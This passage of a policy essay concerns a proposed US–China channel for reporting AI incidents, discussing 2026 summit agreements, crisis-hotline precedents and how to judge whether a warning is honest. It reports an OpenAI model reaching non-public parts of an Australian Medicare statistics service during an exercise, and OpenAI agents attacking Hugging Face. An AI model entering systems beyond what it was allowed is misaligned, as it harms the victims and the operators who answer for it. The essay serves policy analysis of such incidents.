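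Keeping a human in charge does not prevent every AI incident. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military prepared to intercept the ship by force. If it had done so, the United States would have been responsible on either view, because officers would have given the order.

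### An Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in Australia, where Medicare is the public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The breach was public knowledge by late September.

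This is nearly the laboratory case described above, with a real government as the victim, and it remained a dispute with a company. Australia had little legal basis for a claim against the United States, since nothing suggests that American officials directed the exercise, and a due diligence claim would have rested on a contested rule. It also had little political reason to blame the United States. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was its own, the reported harm was small, and an ally that shares intelligence with Australia had no plausible reason to break into Australian health statistics. Australia could also put pressure on OpenAI directly, because the company does business there.

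Australia does accuse governments it thinks are behind an attack. In July 2024 its cyber agency led an international advisory that tied the hacking group APT40 to China's Ministry of State Security. That hacking was deliberate, unlike the Medicare incident, but the advisory suggests how officials might have reacted if the agent in the Medicare system had come from a Chinese laboratory. They would have remembered earlier campaigns, and that Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. They would also have found it hard to check the laboratory's assurance that it had only been running an exercise, because the laboratory would have held the logs.

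Beijing would have similar grounds for suspicion if an OpenAI agent were found in a Chinese ministry's systems, because the company won a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department in June 2025. Neither the contract nor the Chinese law would come close to proving effective control of a particular intrusion, but a government can make a public accusation without such proof. An accident that would lead an ally to complain to the company could therefore lead a rival to allege espionage. Rivalry would explain most of that difference, but the mistaken accusation could do further damage.

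### The September agreement

American and Chinese experts had been discussing such a case before their governments made any agreement. Brookings, a US think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises proposals by two participants. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategic infrastructure, because an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under somebody else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the other government had ordered the attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human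 control", so that the two governments could not use the same words for very different degrees of autonomy.

President Trump and President Xi agreed on something less specific at their summit in Washington in late September 2026. The White House published its account on 25 September and the Chinese government followed a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both. They agree on a dialogue about risks and benefits and on "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but differ on two points:

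- The White House called the subject "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text called it AI. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term.
- The American text promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026".

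These differences are slight, and each government could publish its own wording without stopping the other from going ahead. But if "super intelligence" were taken to mean only the most advanced systems, the American wording would cover fewer incidents than the Chinese wording.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An incident involving a navy's runaway AI agent might therefore fall under either the memorandum or the AI safety channel.

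The fullest American account of the AI channel has come from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported his November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes observed that China's public summary did not mention those subjects.

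### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted shortly afterwards that the United States had not yet published its own account of the meeting.

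If Bessent is right, the promise would make the navy case easier for a victim, since a government could hardly blame the machine after promising that a human would always decide. But it might also discourage honest warnings, because a government that reported its military agent had acted alone would be admitting it had broken the promise.

No details of the channel were announced at the meeting. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on Chinese firms' access to advanced chips, and China had threatened countermeasures. Trump told APEC leaders he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, who thought safety talks had become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said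 Beijing saw infighting in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the channel leaves undefined

Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's own models, which fits the navy and laboratory cases but fits the open-weight attack badly, because a Chinese model that strangers run in a third country is only loosely China's. The false report about the Chinese ship involved an American analyst, but an official might not consider it an AI incident because the model did not break into anything.

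A more exact example is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon that could create a risk of nuclear war. An officer on night duty could apply that test, partly because a detonation is easy to recognise. AI agents probe networks constantly, so a comparable rule for AI incidents would need a threshold, such as any unauthorised access to another government's systems.

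Neither government has said who will staff the channel, and the precedents are poor. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible missile attack. President Yeltsin opened the case used to order a nuclear strike. China has often been reluctant to use crisis lines. Stimson Center's *Prospects for U.S.-China Strategic Stability and Crisis Management* reports that China put off American requests for reliable defence hotlines, and that the two governments could not agree on which Chinese official should take a call from the US defence secretary.

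If a private laboratory causes an incident, its government can use the channel to warn the other side only after the laboratory has noticed the incident and reported it. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack nine days after the attack began, and by then the victim had already found it. Unless both governments require their laboratories to report such incidents quickly, a company that reports late will delay the warning.

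What should happen after an alert is also unsettled. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that a hotline could be "a step in the right direction", but doubted that either government would know how to reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, he cited the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model, but found that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. The recipient could reasonably ask for logs, demand that the sender shut the agent down, or disconnect its own systems. The sender might mistake a disconnection for preparation to retaliate.

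Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reasonably describes the channel as a confidence-building measure without enforcement or verification. Such measures depend on habit, so Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to get used to talking before they need to.

### A warning or a cover story

An alert can help the victim identify which systems to check, and can stop an automated defence from answering an accident with a real attack, without settling blame. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, the line Jiang proposed would let officials say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is valuable because it lets a government send a warning before it knows what happened.

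But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. Washington and Beijing have each disbelieved the other's account of an accident before. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States blamed faulty maps and apologised, but China found the explanation unconvincing, and President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's calls for several days. In February 2023, after Washington revealed that a Chinese balloon was over the United States, Beijing said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that had strayed off course because of force majeure. Washington called it a surveillance balloon and shot it down. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart the same day.

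The 2023 Chinese balloon shows why such messages are hard to judge. American officials never accepted China's claim that it was for weather research, but some later thought the wind might really have blown it off its planned route. Similarly, if a government lost control of an AI agent it had built for spying, its notice could misstate the agent's purpose and still be right that the loss of control was an accident.

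A sincere gesture can worsen a crisis if the other side misreads it. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation in the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit.

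Timing is probably the best test of whether a warning is honest. An attacker who warns the victim before the intrusion is discovered gives up surprise, but one who calls it an accident after discovery loses little. Suppose, for illustration, that a government would give early warning of a real accident with probability 0.6 and of a deliberate attack with probability 0.05. After discovery, it would claim an accident with probability 0.9 if that were true and 0.7 if it were not.

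| Recipient's belief that it was an accident | Before any message | After an early warning | After a late explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Suspicious | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

With these numbers, an early warning persuades even a suspicious recipient, while a late explanation barely changes anyone's mind. Early warnings would lose some of this advantage if attackers learned to admit to small intrusions to hide larger ones. Many real alerts may also arrive late, as OpenAI's message to Hugging Face did.

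A late message could still be useful if the recipient can check it. The sender could list the addresses the agent used, the credentials it took and the files it left behind, and then show that the agent had stopped. This would not prove that nobody gave an order, but the victim could use it to clean up its systems. Governments would hesitate to hand over such a list if it might later be used as evidence against them, and the sentences they published in September do not address this. They would give up little by adding a clause stating that a notice is not an admission of responsibility. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, expects cooperation to begin with non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust could hold back even that.
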